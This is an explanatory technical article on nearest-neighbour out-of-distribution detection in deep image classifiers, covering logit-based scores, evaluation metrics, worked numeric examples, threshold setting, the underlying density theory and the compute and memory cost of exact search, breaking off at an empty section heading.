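# Nearest-neighbour out-of-distribution detection in deep feature space and what it costs at inference

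## The detection task and what counts as a single pass

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and the rest are OOD. In most benchmarks, the OOD inputs are images of classes that were absent from training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) compares this task with closely related ones. In open-set recognition, researchers train a model on some classes of a dataset and test it on all of them. In anomaly detection, there are usually no class labels, and the training data may contain a few abnormal examples.

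Nearest-neighbour detectors measure how far an input's internal representation lies from the stored representations of training examples, and they treat distant inputs as OOD. This comparison takes time and memory. Other detectors avoid it by calculating a score from numbers the network has already produced, so the practical question is how much the comparison improves detection for the time and memory it uses. The added time matters most when the answer is urgent. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, give autonomous driving as a case where the delay of the check becomes a top priority.

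### Why a classifier answers anyway

An image classifier turns pixels into a label in one run from input to output, called a forward pass. Each layer transforms the output of the layer before it. The penultimate layer produces a list of numbers, the feature vector z, which has 512 entries in a common small network (ResNet-18) and 2,048 in a larger one (ResNet-50). The final layer is linear. For each class c it holds a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c, and it computes a raw class score, the logit:

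f_c = w_c · z + b_c

The class with the largest logit becomes the prediction. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

These probabilities always add up to one across the known classes, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". A network trained on cats and dogs must therefore split all its probability between the two, even when the picture shows an airplane.

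The answer is also often confident, partly because of what the classifier learns in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier learns features that separate its own classes and need not learn any others. If an airplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats, its "dog" logit will be high, even though the airplane looks nothing like a dog. Softmax adds to the effect because its exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and found that the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

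*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network makes the top probability tend to 1. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network built from them is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a single linear function (plus a constant) inside each. Scaled up far enough, almost any input enters a region that it never leaves, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the scaling. The result does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

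A detector adds a score to the classifier's label, indicating whether to trust that label. It is limited by what the network has computed. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats largely overlapped, and a standard distance-based detector did barely better than chance. They conclude that using such a classifier to detect unseen classes is fundamentally misguided. Even if that conclusion goes too far, no detector can recover a difference that training has erased from the features it reads.

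### Score, threshold and error rates

Most detectors compute a score S(x) for the input x, accept x as ID if S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and flag it as OOD otherwise. Sun, Ming and colleagues established the nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). Their score is the negative of the distance to the k-th nearest stored feature vector, and they set λ so that a high fraction of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes. Setting the threshold this way requires no OOD examples, which is convenient because whoever deploys a system rarely knows what OOD inputs it will receive.

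Two numbers summarise how well a score works. We can calculate both from an invented test in which the detector gives each of 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs a score of 1, 2 or 3.

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 |

At a threshold of 2, the detector accepts 80 + 15 = 95 of the ID inputs and wrongly accepts 20 + 30 = 50 of the OOD inputs. The false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95), where lower is better, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold, here 50%.

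AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. *In or Out?* (2023), a critique of ImageNet test sets, specifies that ties count as half. The table contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of ID and OOD inputs. The ID input scores higher in 80 × 80 + 15 × 50 = 7,150 of them. Another 80 × 20 + 15 × 30 + 5 × 50 = 2,300 are ties, worth 1,150. The AUROC is therefore 8,300 / 10,000, or 83%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Even with an AUROC of 83%, the detector misses half of the OOD inputs at the usual threshold, so both figures are useful.

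Under the 95% convention, even a good detector flags one ID input in twenty. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and uses the detector in the table. It flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, and catches 50 of the 100 OOD inputs, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC reflects this, because neither depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned of the same weakness in AUROC when the two groups differ greatly in size.

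Papers also disagree about which group to call "positive". Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID inputs as positive, as do Sun and colleagues. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the most widely used common benchmark, treat OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is the same either way, provided the sign of the score is flipped too, but FPR95 is not. Read literally with OOD as positive, FPR95 would be the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, adopts OpenOOD's labels but still defines FPR95 at the point where 95% of ID data passes. This definition by ID acceptance is the common one, but the definition is worth checking before comparing figures from two papers.

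### Two scores from the logits

The oldest score in regular use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is simply the largest p_c. For a three-class network with logits (5, 2, 1), the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, their sum is 158.5, and

MSP = 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.936

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead. Energy is minus the logarithm of that same sum of exponentials. (The general formula includes a temperature T that rescales the logits; with T = 1 it drops out.) Since low energy goes with ID inputs, detectors use the negative energy, so that a higher score again means ID:

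−E = ln(exp(5) + exp(2) + exp(1)) = ln(158.5) = 5.07

The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the negative energy, here 5 − 5.07 = −0.07, and exp(−0.07) is roughly 0.93. MSP therefore depends on the gaps between logits but not on their overall level. Subtracting 3 from every logit, which gives (2, −1, −2), leaves MSP at 0.936 but lowers the negative energy to 2.07. If a network tends to produce larger logits overall for familiar inputs, energy reflects the difference in level, while MSP does not. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

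MSP can be useful even when it gives strange inputs a high probability, because detection depends on ranking. The digit network that gave noise an average probability of 91% still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, since real digits usually scored even higher. Energy beats MSP in some tests but not in others. On the six OOD sets Liu and colleagues used with CIFAR-10, energy cut average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tabulates results for a different network and different OOD sets, in which energy did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 (48% against 37%) but better on the much larger ImageNet-1K (50% against 57%).

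Because both scores are computed from the logits, they also can't distinguish uncertainty about the label from unfamiliarity with the image. An ID photograph that shows two known objects, for example, makes the network unsure which label to choose, so it can score like an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K and found that logit-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60%. That result is the main reason to look instead at the feature vector, which usually holds more information than the class scores derived from it.

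### What a single pass leaves out

The nearest-neighbour detector runs the network once per input, as MSP does, and takes the feature vector from that run. Its extra computation is the search that follows, which compares the new vector with stored vectors computed beforehand and grows with the number of stored examples. The term "single-pass detector" is therefore best kept for a method that needs one forward pass plus arithmetic that does not grow with the training set.

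Detectors can be grouped into four kinds by what they do after the first forward pass. The kind that needs the least computation uses only the logits, as MSP and energy do. The next combines the feature vector with a small set of fixed statistics, such as the mean feature vector of each class, and includes scores based on decision boundaries, covariances and subspaces. The third searches stored examples, and the fourth runs further passes through a network.

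ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, needs two forward passes and one backward pass. It runs the image through the network, then uses the backward pass to calculate the gradient of the top softmax probability with respect to the pixels. It shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises this probability, runs the altered image through the network, and scores the result with the logits divided by a large temperature. The shift tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks, five by default in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Each member needs its own forward pass and its own copy of the weights, so both computation and memory grow linearly with the number of members (*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural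 network ensembles*, 2024). Unlike the other examples, an ensemble is not post-hoc, meaning that one cannot add it to a single trained network without more training.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) counts the extra arithmetic and stored data for several detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. In the table below, ViM is a subspace score, and MDS++ measures a covariance-scaled distance to each of the 1,000 class means.

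| Kind | Example | Extra arithmetic, as a share of one forward pass | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits only | MSP | under 0.0001% | none |
| Features and fixed statistics | ViM | 0.06% | 8.6 MB |
| Features and fixed statistics | MDS++ | 113% | 25 MB |
| Features and a search | k-NN, full feature bank | 64% | 10,495 MB |
| Extra passes | ODIN | 300% | two numbers |

The k-NN row stands out more for memory than for arithmetic, because the feature bank holds 2.6 billion numbers, a 2,048-number vector for each of about 1.28 million training images. MDS++ counts as single-pass because the resources it needs do not depend on the size of the training set. It still does more arithmetic than the full k-NN search, because it repeats a computationally heavy distance calculation for every class. Operation counts do not determine latency, which also depends on hardware and software.

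*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* distinguishes setup time, spent once before deployment, from inference time, spent on every input. Collecting the feature bank is part of setup, and the k-NN detector was slow at both setup and inference. Setup time may matter little to a team that rarely retrains its network.

### The benchmark datasets

Most published figures come from two families of tests, one based on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet-1K. In OpenOOD v1.5, the CIFAR-10 test uses that dataset's ten classes (50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels) as ID. Its near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, resemble the training classes. Its far-OOD sets plainly differ from them and contain digits (MNIST and SVHN), textures and scenes (Places365). The ImageNet-1K test uses that dataset's 1,000 classes as ID, with SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD sets and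 iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues grouped these sets by how hard they are to detect, because nearness is difficult to judge by meaning alone when there are 1,000 varied classes. Older papers, including Sun and colleagues', test mainly on far-OOD sets, so their headline figures describe performance on the easier cases.

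## Building the nearest-neighbour detector

Earlier distance-based detectors modelled each class's features as a multivariate normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean and a covariance. Sun and colleagues tested their networks' features for normality, and every class failed. Their detector uses only distances to stored features, so it doesn't assume that the features follow a particular distribution.

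### The procedure

The detector needs a trained network, its training images, a number of neighbours k and a threshold λ. The score does not use class labels, although the network learned its features from them. The first four steps are setup, and the last two run for every input.

1. Run every training image through the network and keep its penultimate feature vector z.
2. Divide each vector by its length ‖z‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result, u = z / ‖z‖, has length 1.
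3. Store these unit-length vectors, u_1 to u_n, as the feature bank.
4. Score a set of ID inputs and set λ so that 95% of them score at least λ.
5. For a new input, compute u in the same way and find r_k(u), the Euclidean distance from u to its k-th nearest vector in the bank.
6. Accept the input as ID if −r_k(u) ≥ λ, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

For unit-length vectors, the squared distance between u and v equals 2 − 2(u · v). Ranking neighbours by Euclidean distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity, so a search library that supports either one works. Some libraries return squared distances, which is fine as long as the threshold is also a squared distance.

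### A worked example

Suppose that a network has only two features and that the bank holds six examples, three from class A and three from class B.

| Stored example | Raw features z | Length | Unit-length features u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (24, 7) | 25 | (0.960, 0.280) |
| A2 | (12, 5) | 13 | (0.923, 0.385) |
| A3 | (15, 8) | 17 | (0.882, 0.471) |
| B1 | (8, 15) | 17 | (0.471, 0.882) |
| B2 | (5, 12) | 13 | (0.385, 0.923) |
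| B3 | (7, 24) | 25 | (0.280, 0.960) |

The detector now receives two new inputs, P and Q. P is an ID input from class A, with raw features (35, 12) that normalise to (0.946, 0.324). Q is an OOD input, with raw features (4, 3) that normalise to (0.800, 0.600). Their distances to their nearest neighbours in the bank are as follows.

| Input | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (ID) | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.159 | 0.733 |
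| Q (OOD) | 0.153 | 0.248 | 0.358 | 0.434 |

With k = 2, P scores −0.064 and Q scores −0.248. Any threshold between these two values separates them.

### Setting the threshold

We have no other ID inputs, so we can set the threshold from the bank itself. For each stored example, we find the distance to its second-nearest neighbour among the other five. These distances are 0.206 for A1, A3, B1 and B3, and 0.111 for A2 and B2. Six examples are too few for a 95% rule, so we set λ = −0.206, which accepts all six. The detector then accepts P and flags Q.

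The search for a stored example's neighbours should exclude the example itself, because an ordinary search of the bank returns it first, at distance zero. The nearest other example is then counted as the second-nearest neighbour. In the worked example, this lowers the largest distance from 0.206 to 0.111 and makes the threshold too strict. A class A input with raw features (56, 33) lies 0.138 from its second-nearest neighbour, so the correct threshold accepts it and the faulty one rejects it. With k = 1, every stored example's distance is zero, so the detector rejects any input that is not an exact copy of a stored example. Searching for k + 1 neighbours and discarding the example itself fixes the error.

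Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, set their threshold from the distances between points in the bank, aiming to reject 1% of ID inputs. They trained four networks on simulated radar images with heavy noise added. Across these networks and k = 1, 10 and 100, the detector rejected between 1.0% and 1.7% of new images of the same kind. They must have excluded each point's zero distance to itself, since otherwise k = 1 would have rejected everything. Most of the rates are slightly above the target, as one would expect if a network maps its training images slightly closer together than new ones. Setting the threshold on held-out ID inputs avoids both problems, so it is the better choice when there are enough of them.

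The same experiment shows that the network may classify a flagged image correctly, because a large k-NN distance means only that the image's features are unusual for the training set. With k = 1, the detector flagged between 48% and 92% of simulated images without the added noise, yet the networks classified those images accurately. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, on which the networks were less accurate.

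### Why the vectors need unit length

If we skip step 2 in the worked example, the detector fails. The raw distance to the second-nearest neighbour is 20.4 for P, the ID input, and 9.1 for Q, the OOD input, so Q appears closer to the training data. P points in almost the same direction as the class A examples but is far from them because it is much longer. Q is short, which limits its distance from the training examples.

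Sun and colleagues found that ID inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, so the raw distances between ID features can be large. On ImageNet, scaling features to unit length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to an average of 38%, which implies that the detector accepted nearly every OOD input without scaling.

Scaling discards the length of the vector, which helps identify ID inputs, but raw distance uses this information in the wrong direction. The size of the effect depends on the network, and the 61-point figure comes from only one. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, used raw distances on features from an ImageNet network. They treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as normal and the other nine as anomalies, and reached an average AUROC of 92.5%. Unit length is the safer default, but raw distance is worth testing when there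 is a reason to leave out the scaling.

### Which layer, and how to train it

The best layer to use depends on how the network was trained. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, a loss that rewards a high probability for the correct class. Supervised contrastive training instead pulls the features of same-class examples together and pushes those of different classes apart. It usually adds a projection head, a small network that compresses the penultimate features before the loss is calculated. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet network, the head reduced the features from 2,048 dimensions to 128.

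Searching the penultimate features gave better detection than searching the head's output on all four OOD sets. Sun and colleagues suggest that the head's output preserves less information because it is much smaller. They did not compare earlier layers.

With contrastive training, the k-NN detector's average FPR95 fell from 29% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 38% on ImageNet. Tighter classes plausibly explain much of this drop, because they leave more empty space in which an OOD input can stand out. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function, since on CIFAR-10 the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100.

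*Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017) reports an older experiment with a similar result. They trained networks on STL-10, a set of object photographs, and tested whether a neighbour-based score could pick out house numbers. With ordinary training, its AUROC was 79.8%, slightly below the 81.0% of a score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities. Adding a loss term that pulled same-class features together helped the neighbour-based score more, raising it to 87.0% while the softmax score rose to 85.7%.

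The search is post-hoc, so it can be added to a finished network, but its best published results depend on a training method that the network may not have had. Capping unusually large entries of the feature vector, a technique called activation rectification (ReAct), improves detection without retraining. When Sun and colleagues applied it, average FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 38% to 26%.

### Choosing k

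A small k makes the score depend on one or two stored examples, so a single mislabelled or odd training image can make an OOD input look familiar. A large k averages out the effect of such images but can reach beyond the input's own class. In the worked example, each class has three stored examples, so with k = 4 the search for P has to include one from class B, and P's distance jumps to 0.733. Q lies between the classes and its distance is only 0.434, so the ranking of P and Q is reversed.

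Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose k on validation data.

| ID dataset | Chosen k | Training images per class | k as a share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | about 1,280 | 78% |

The chosen k is always smaller than the size of a class, but the ratio between them is not fixed. On ImageNet, k = 1,000 comes close to measuring the distance to the far side of the nearest class. On an unbalanced dataset, a k larger than a rare class would make the detector more likely to reject genuine inputs from that class. The best k also shrinks with the feature bank. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10.

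Within a sensible range, k often matters little. In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) varied k from 5 to 100 on six pairs of datasets. With a Swin Transformer, AUROC changed by at most half a percentage point. With a ResNet-50, AUROC was stable on four pairs but fell by about four points on the other two, for example from 80.9% to 76.9% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. Bergman and colleagues found that two neighbours usually worked best, though by a small margin. A short search over values spaced roughly by factors of two to five is enough, and is worth repeating when the network or the size of the bank changes.

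The detector can also average the distances to all k nearest neighbours instead of using only the k-th. Sun and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet, with the best k for each, and found similar performance. They kept the k-th distance because it fits their theory more directly.

Other papers use the same name for different formulas. Kuan and Mueller average cosine distances, and Bergman and colleagues average squared Euclidean distances. *Catalyst* (2026) defines its "KNN" baseline as the average Euclidean distance, without scaling the features to unit length. The averaging should matter little, but the missing scaling could matter a lot. "KNN" results are comparable only if they use the same formula.

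### From distance to density

We can expect the k-th distance to work because it depends on how dense the ID features are around a point. The denser they are, the closer the k-th neighbour is. We can therefore use this distance to estimate p_in(u), the density of ID features around u.

Vectors of length 1 with m entries lie on the surface of a sphere, and that surface has m − 1 dimensions. A small patch of radius r on it has an area of about c r^(m−1), where c is a constant that depends only on m. The share of ID features that fall inside the patch is roughly the density times this area. If the patch reaches exactly to the k-th neighbour, it contains k of the n stored vectors, a share of k/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the density gives

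estimated p_in(u) = k / (c n r_k^(m−1))

In the worked example, m = 2, so the "sphere" is a circle and the patch is an arc of length about 2r, which gives c = 2. With k = 2 and n = 6, the estimated density is 2 / (2 × 6 × 0.064) = 2.6 at P and 2 / (2 × 6 × 0.248) = 0.67 at Q. The density is higher at P, the ID input, as expected.

The estimated density always falls as the distance grows, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. A detector should still store and compare distances, because with 2,048 features the exponent is 2,047, and a distance only 1% longer lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million.

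### The theorem and what it assumes

Sun and colleagues go further and connect the detector to the best possible decision rule. They suppose that a fraction ε of test inputs are OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with features u is ID is then

p(ID | u) = (1 − ε) p_in(u) / [(1 − ε) p_in(u) + ε p_out(u)]

where p_out is the density of OOD features. The ideal detector accepts the input when this probability is at least some level β. The theorem states that the k-NN detector makes exactly the same decisions as this rule does with estimated densities in place of the true ones, provided that

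λ = −[(1 − β)(1 − ε) k / (β ε c n c_0)]^(1/(m−1))

The constant c_0 comes from an assumption about OOD inputs. Nobody knows p_out in advance, so Sun and colleagues assume that OOD features are equally likely to appear anywhere that ID features are rare. They set the estimated p_out to c_0 wherever the estimated p_in is below a cut-off t, and to zero everywhere else, with

t = β ε c_0 / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)]

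This definition almost guarantees the result. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, t equals c_0 / 9. Where the estimated ID density p_in is at least c_0 / 9, the estimated OOD density is zero by definition, so the estimated probability of being ID is 1 and the rule accepts. Where p_in is lower, the probability is 0.9 p_in / (0.9 p_in + 0.1 c_0), which is below one half because p_in is below c_0 / 9, so the rule rejects. The rule therefore accepts exactly when the estimated ID density is at least t, and the formula for λ only converts t into a distance.

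The proof does not depend on any property of the network or the data, or on the density estimate being accurate. Any score that rises with an estimated density would satisfy a theorem of the same form. The formula also does not help set the threshold, because ε and c_0 are unknown in practice. For any fixed ε and c_0, every negative λ corresponds to some β, so the 95% rule always agrees with the theorem for some β, but the user cannot identify which one.

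The theorem explicitly assumes that OOD inputs spread evenly over the sparse regions, in which case thresholding the ID density is the right policy. If they cluster close to the training classes, as near-OOD inputs do, density alone may detect them poorly.

### The problem of dimension

Whether the detector approximates the ideal rule therefore depends on how close the estimated density is to the true one. Sun and colleagues rely here on Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, who proved that the total error of the estimate in d dimensions is at most a constant times

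(k/n)^(1/d) + k^(−1/2)

The first term reflects blurring from averaging the density over the whole patch, which increases with the size of the patch. The second reflects chance variation in where the k neighbours fall. Sun and colleagues restate the bound more strongly, with the error shrinking faster than this sum, but the proof supports only the version with a constant.

For ImageNet, k = 1,000, n = 1.28 million and d = m − 1 = 2,047. The second term is a modest 0.03. The first is

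(1,000 / 1,280,000)^(1/2,047) = 0.997

A value of 0.997 means that the term has barely fallen from 1. It can't be read as an error of 99.7%, because the constant is unknown. A bank 100 times larger would lower the term only to 0.994, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of images. Another estimator would not help, since Zhao and Lai also proved that no method can improve on a worst-case rate of n^(−1/(d+2)), which here is 0.993.

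The bound's conditions also suit OOD detection poorly. The bound requires the ID density to stay above a positive minimum wherever ID inputs occur, and it covers error only in that region, but many OOD inputs should lie outside it. For distributions whose density fades gradually towards zero, Zhao and Lai found the estimate inaccurate in the tails, where a detector has to make its decisions.

In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) imagine 50,000 points scattered evenly in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that captures ten of the points needs sides of length 0.9958, so the "neighbourhood" spans nearly the full width of the space in every dimension. To counter this, they retrain the network so that each class score depends only on the most relevant entries of the feature vector. With CIFAR-100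 as ID, this cut the k-NN detector's average FPR95 from 47% to 31%.

The improvement is large, but it is only indirect evidence that dimension was the cause. In Ghosal and colleagues' formula for the test-time score, the search still uses the whole feature vector of the retrained network, so retraining may have helped mainly by making the features cleaner. They also note that too few dimensions lose information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs. For example, the projection head's 128 dimensions would lower the first error term from 0.997 to about 0.945, yet it detected OOD inputs less well.

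A more common reply is that real features do not fill the space available to them. Just as a sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional object in three dimensions, the features of natural images may lie on a surface with far fewer than 2,047 dimensions. The error plausibly depends on the number of dimensions of that surface, called the intrinsic dimension. But the intrinsic dimension would have to be very low for the bound to be useful. With ten dimensions the first term is still 0.49, and it only falls to 0.1 with about three.

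Intrinsic dimension is also hard to measure. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) found that the standard estimators, which infer the dimension from ratios of nearest-neighbour distances, fall far below the true value when it is high. They also proved that the intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in most common networks, yet the estimates typically rise in the early layers. The estimates therefore do not track the true dimension even in relative terms, and a low published figure is weak support for the k-NN bound. The proof does imply an upper limit, since features cannot have a higher intrinsic dimension than the images they come from. But the dimension of the images is also uncertain, and researchers often estimate it with the same tools.

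The detector only needs OOD inputs to have larger k-NN distances than most ID inputs, which doesn't require an accurate density estimate. Even a badly wrong estimate can still put inputs in the right order. The experiments test that ordering directly, and an FPR95 of 11% on CIFAR-10, with 512 features, would be impossible if distances in high dimensions carried no information. Measured accuracy is therefore a better reason to use the score than the density argument, which is best treated as motivation.

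### Earlier nearest-neighbour detectors

Bergman and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour anomaly detection was not new in 2020, citing work from 2002. Sun and colleagues present their work as the first to show that nearest-neighbour distance is effective for OOD detection. That claim can apply only to OOD detection with deep networks, and even there it needs qualifying.

In 2017, Mandelbaum and Weinshall searched for nearest neighbours in a classifier's penultimate-layer features and tested the resulting score on images from unknown classes. Each of the k neighbours has a weight that shrinks with distance, and the score is the share of the total weight held by neighbours with the predicted label. If all k neighbours have that label, the score is 1 however far away they are, so it measures agreement among the neighbours more than distance from the training data.

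Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, found an input's 75 nearest neighbours in every layer of the network. For each possible label, their method counts the neighbours that have a different label and compares the count with those of held-out ID images. This gives a "credibility" between 0 and 1, which is low when the neighbours' labels disagree unusually often. On pictures of letters, a network trained on handwritten digits had an average credibility of 6% and an average top softmax probability of 33%. For a house-number network given object photographs, the figures were 15% and 52%. These averages suggest that the method recognises strange inputs, but they are not detection rates, because they do not show how many ID inputs would score equally low. Like the 2017 score, credibility depends on labels, so a remote input whose neighbours all share a label can still receive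 high credibility.

Bergman and colleagues' method is the closest to the later detector because it scores inputs by a plain distance in a deep network's feature space. Sun and colleagues cite this work but classify it as anomaly detection, which usually treats a single class as normal. Bergman and colleagues blur that distinction with a test that treats all CIFAR-10 classes but one as normal, where they reached an AUROC of 71.7%. However, their network had learned its features from ImageNet and never used the CIFAR-10 labels.

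The new contribution of the 2022 paper by Sun and colleagues is narrower than they claimed. They applied a plain distance score to the features of the same classifier whose inputs it checks, identified unit-length features and contrastive training as the conditions for success, and showed that the method works on ImageNet. Kuan and Mueller made a similar recommendation at almost the same time, in a July 2022 workshop paper, and wondered why recent studies had overlooked such a simple method.

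## Calculating the cost of the search

The computing resources an exact search needs depend mostly on three numbers: how many vectors the feature bank holds (n), how many entries each vector has (d), and how many bytes each entry occupies. With these numbers, one can estimate the arithmetic, the memory and the shortest possible search time before building the detector.

### Arithmetic and memory

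Comparing a query with one stored vector means multiplying d pairs of entries and adding up the products, which takes d multiply-adds. The search repeats this for every vector in the bank, so

arithmetic per query = n × d multiply-adds = 2 × n × d operations

memory = n × d × bytes per number

The factor of 2 follows the common convention of counting a multiply-add as two operations, as NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* does. Descriptions of networks often count each multiply-add as one "FLOP" instead, so the figure given for the same ResNet-50 may be either 4.1 or 8.2 billion FLOPs. Mixing the two conventions makes a search appear to need twice or half as much computation as it does.

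### From distances to one matrix multiplication

The obvious way to compute a squared distance is to subtract the two vectors, square each difference and add up the squares. *Fast and exact fixed-radius neighbor search based on sorting* (2022) puts this at 3d − 1 operations per stored vector. The alternative is to expand the square:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v)

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2(u · v), and the dot product needs only 2d − 1 operations. In the earlier worked example, the dot product of P and A2 is 0.99792, so the squared distance is 2 − 1.99584 = 0.00416 and the distance is 0.064, as before. The detector can rank all the stored vectors by dot product and convert only the k-th largest dot product into a distance.

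Computing the dot products as one matrix multiplication matters more than saving a third of the operations. If the bank is a matrix U with n rows and a batch of B queries is a matrix Q with B rows, the product QUᵀ contains all B × n dot products, with one row per query. For the six stored examples and two inputs in the worked example, one multiplication gives all twelve. Johnson, Douze and Jégou (2017), in *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs*, run exact search this way because chip makers have optimized matrix multiplication more than almost any other operation.

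Their software became Faiss, the open-source search library that Sun and colleagues used for their detector. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) explains that Faiss computes distances directly when there are few queries and switches to matrix multiplication when the batch is large enough. This makes each comparison faster but does not reduce the number of comparisons. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) likewise notes that Faiss lowers the constant factor but leaves the growth rate unchanged, so a bank twice as large still takes about twice as long to search.

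Some exact methods skip parts of the bank that provably contain no near neighbour. They work in low dimensions, but Douze and colleagues note that in high dimensions they are no faster than comparing the query with everything in the bank.

### Selecting the k-th neighbour

After computing n distances, the search has to find the k-th smallest. Sorting them all would work but is unnecessary, and Johnson and colleagues found that a full sort on a GPU was more than ten times slower than the specialised selection methods they compared.

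On a CPU, the usual method keeps the k smallest distances found so far in a heap, a structure that gives quick access to the largest of them. The search compares each new distance with that largest one and discards it if it is bigger. For ImageNet, with k = 1,000 and a bank stored in random order, only about 8,200 of the 1.28 million distances would enter the heap. Each of the others needs only one comparison after the 2,048 multiply-adds used to compute it.

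Selection is harder for a GPU than this count suggests, because the units that multiply matrices cannot do comparisons. In *TPU-KNN*, Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022) calculate how many ordinary instructions a chip can run per dot product before they slow the multiplication. For vectors with 128 entries, the limit on an A100 GPU is 16, too few for exact selection. The limit is proportional to d, so the same formula gives 64 for the 512 features of a ResNet-18 and 256 for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. Longer feature vectors therefore increase the total computation in the search but reduce the share spent on selection.

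A detector that only has to accept or reject an input can skip selection. The k-th distance is within the threshold exactly when at least k stored vectors are, so the detector can count those vectors instead. It needs the k-th distance only when the score itself is required, for example to set the threshold or calculate AUROC.

### ImageNet with a ResNet-50

With 2,048 features for each of the 1,281,167 training images, the bank holds

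1,281,167 × 2,048 = 2,623,830,016 numbers

At 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per number, it occupies 10.5 GB. One query takes 2.62 billion multiply-adds, or 5.25 billion operations.

The counts in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* match this calculation. Its k-NN detector stores exactly this many numbers and does 1,049.53 billion operations per batch, or 5.25 billion per image at the batch size of 200 used in the paper's timing tests. The paper reports the search as 64.17% of one forward pass, which implies that the network does 8.18 billion operations per image. The multiply-adds account for the full search count, so that count excludes selecting the nearest neighbours.

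By this measure, the search would take as much arithmetic as one forward pass at about 2.0 million training images. With 100 million images, it would take as much as 50 forward passes, and the bank would occupy 819 GB.

### CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18

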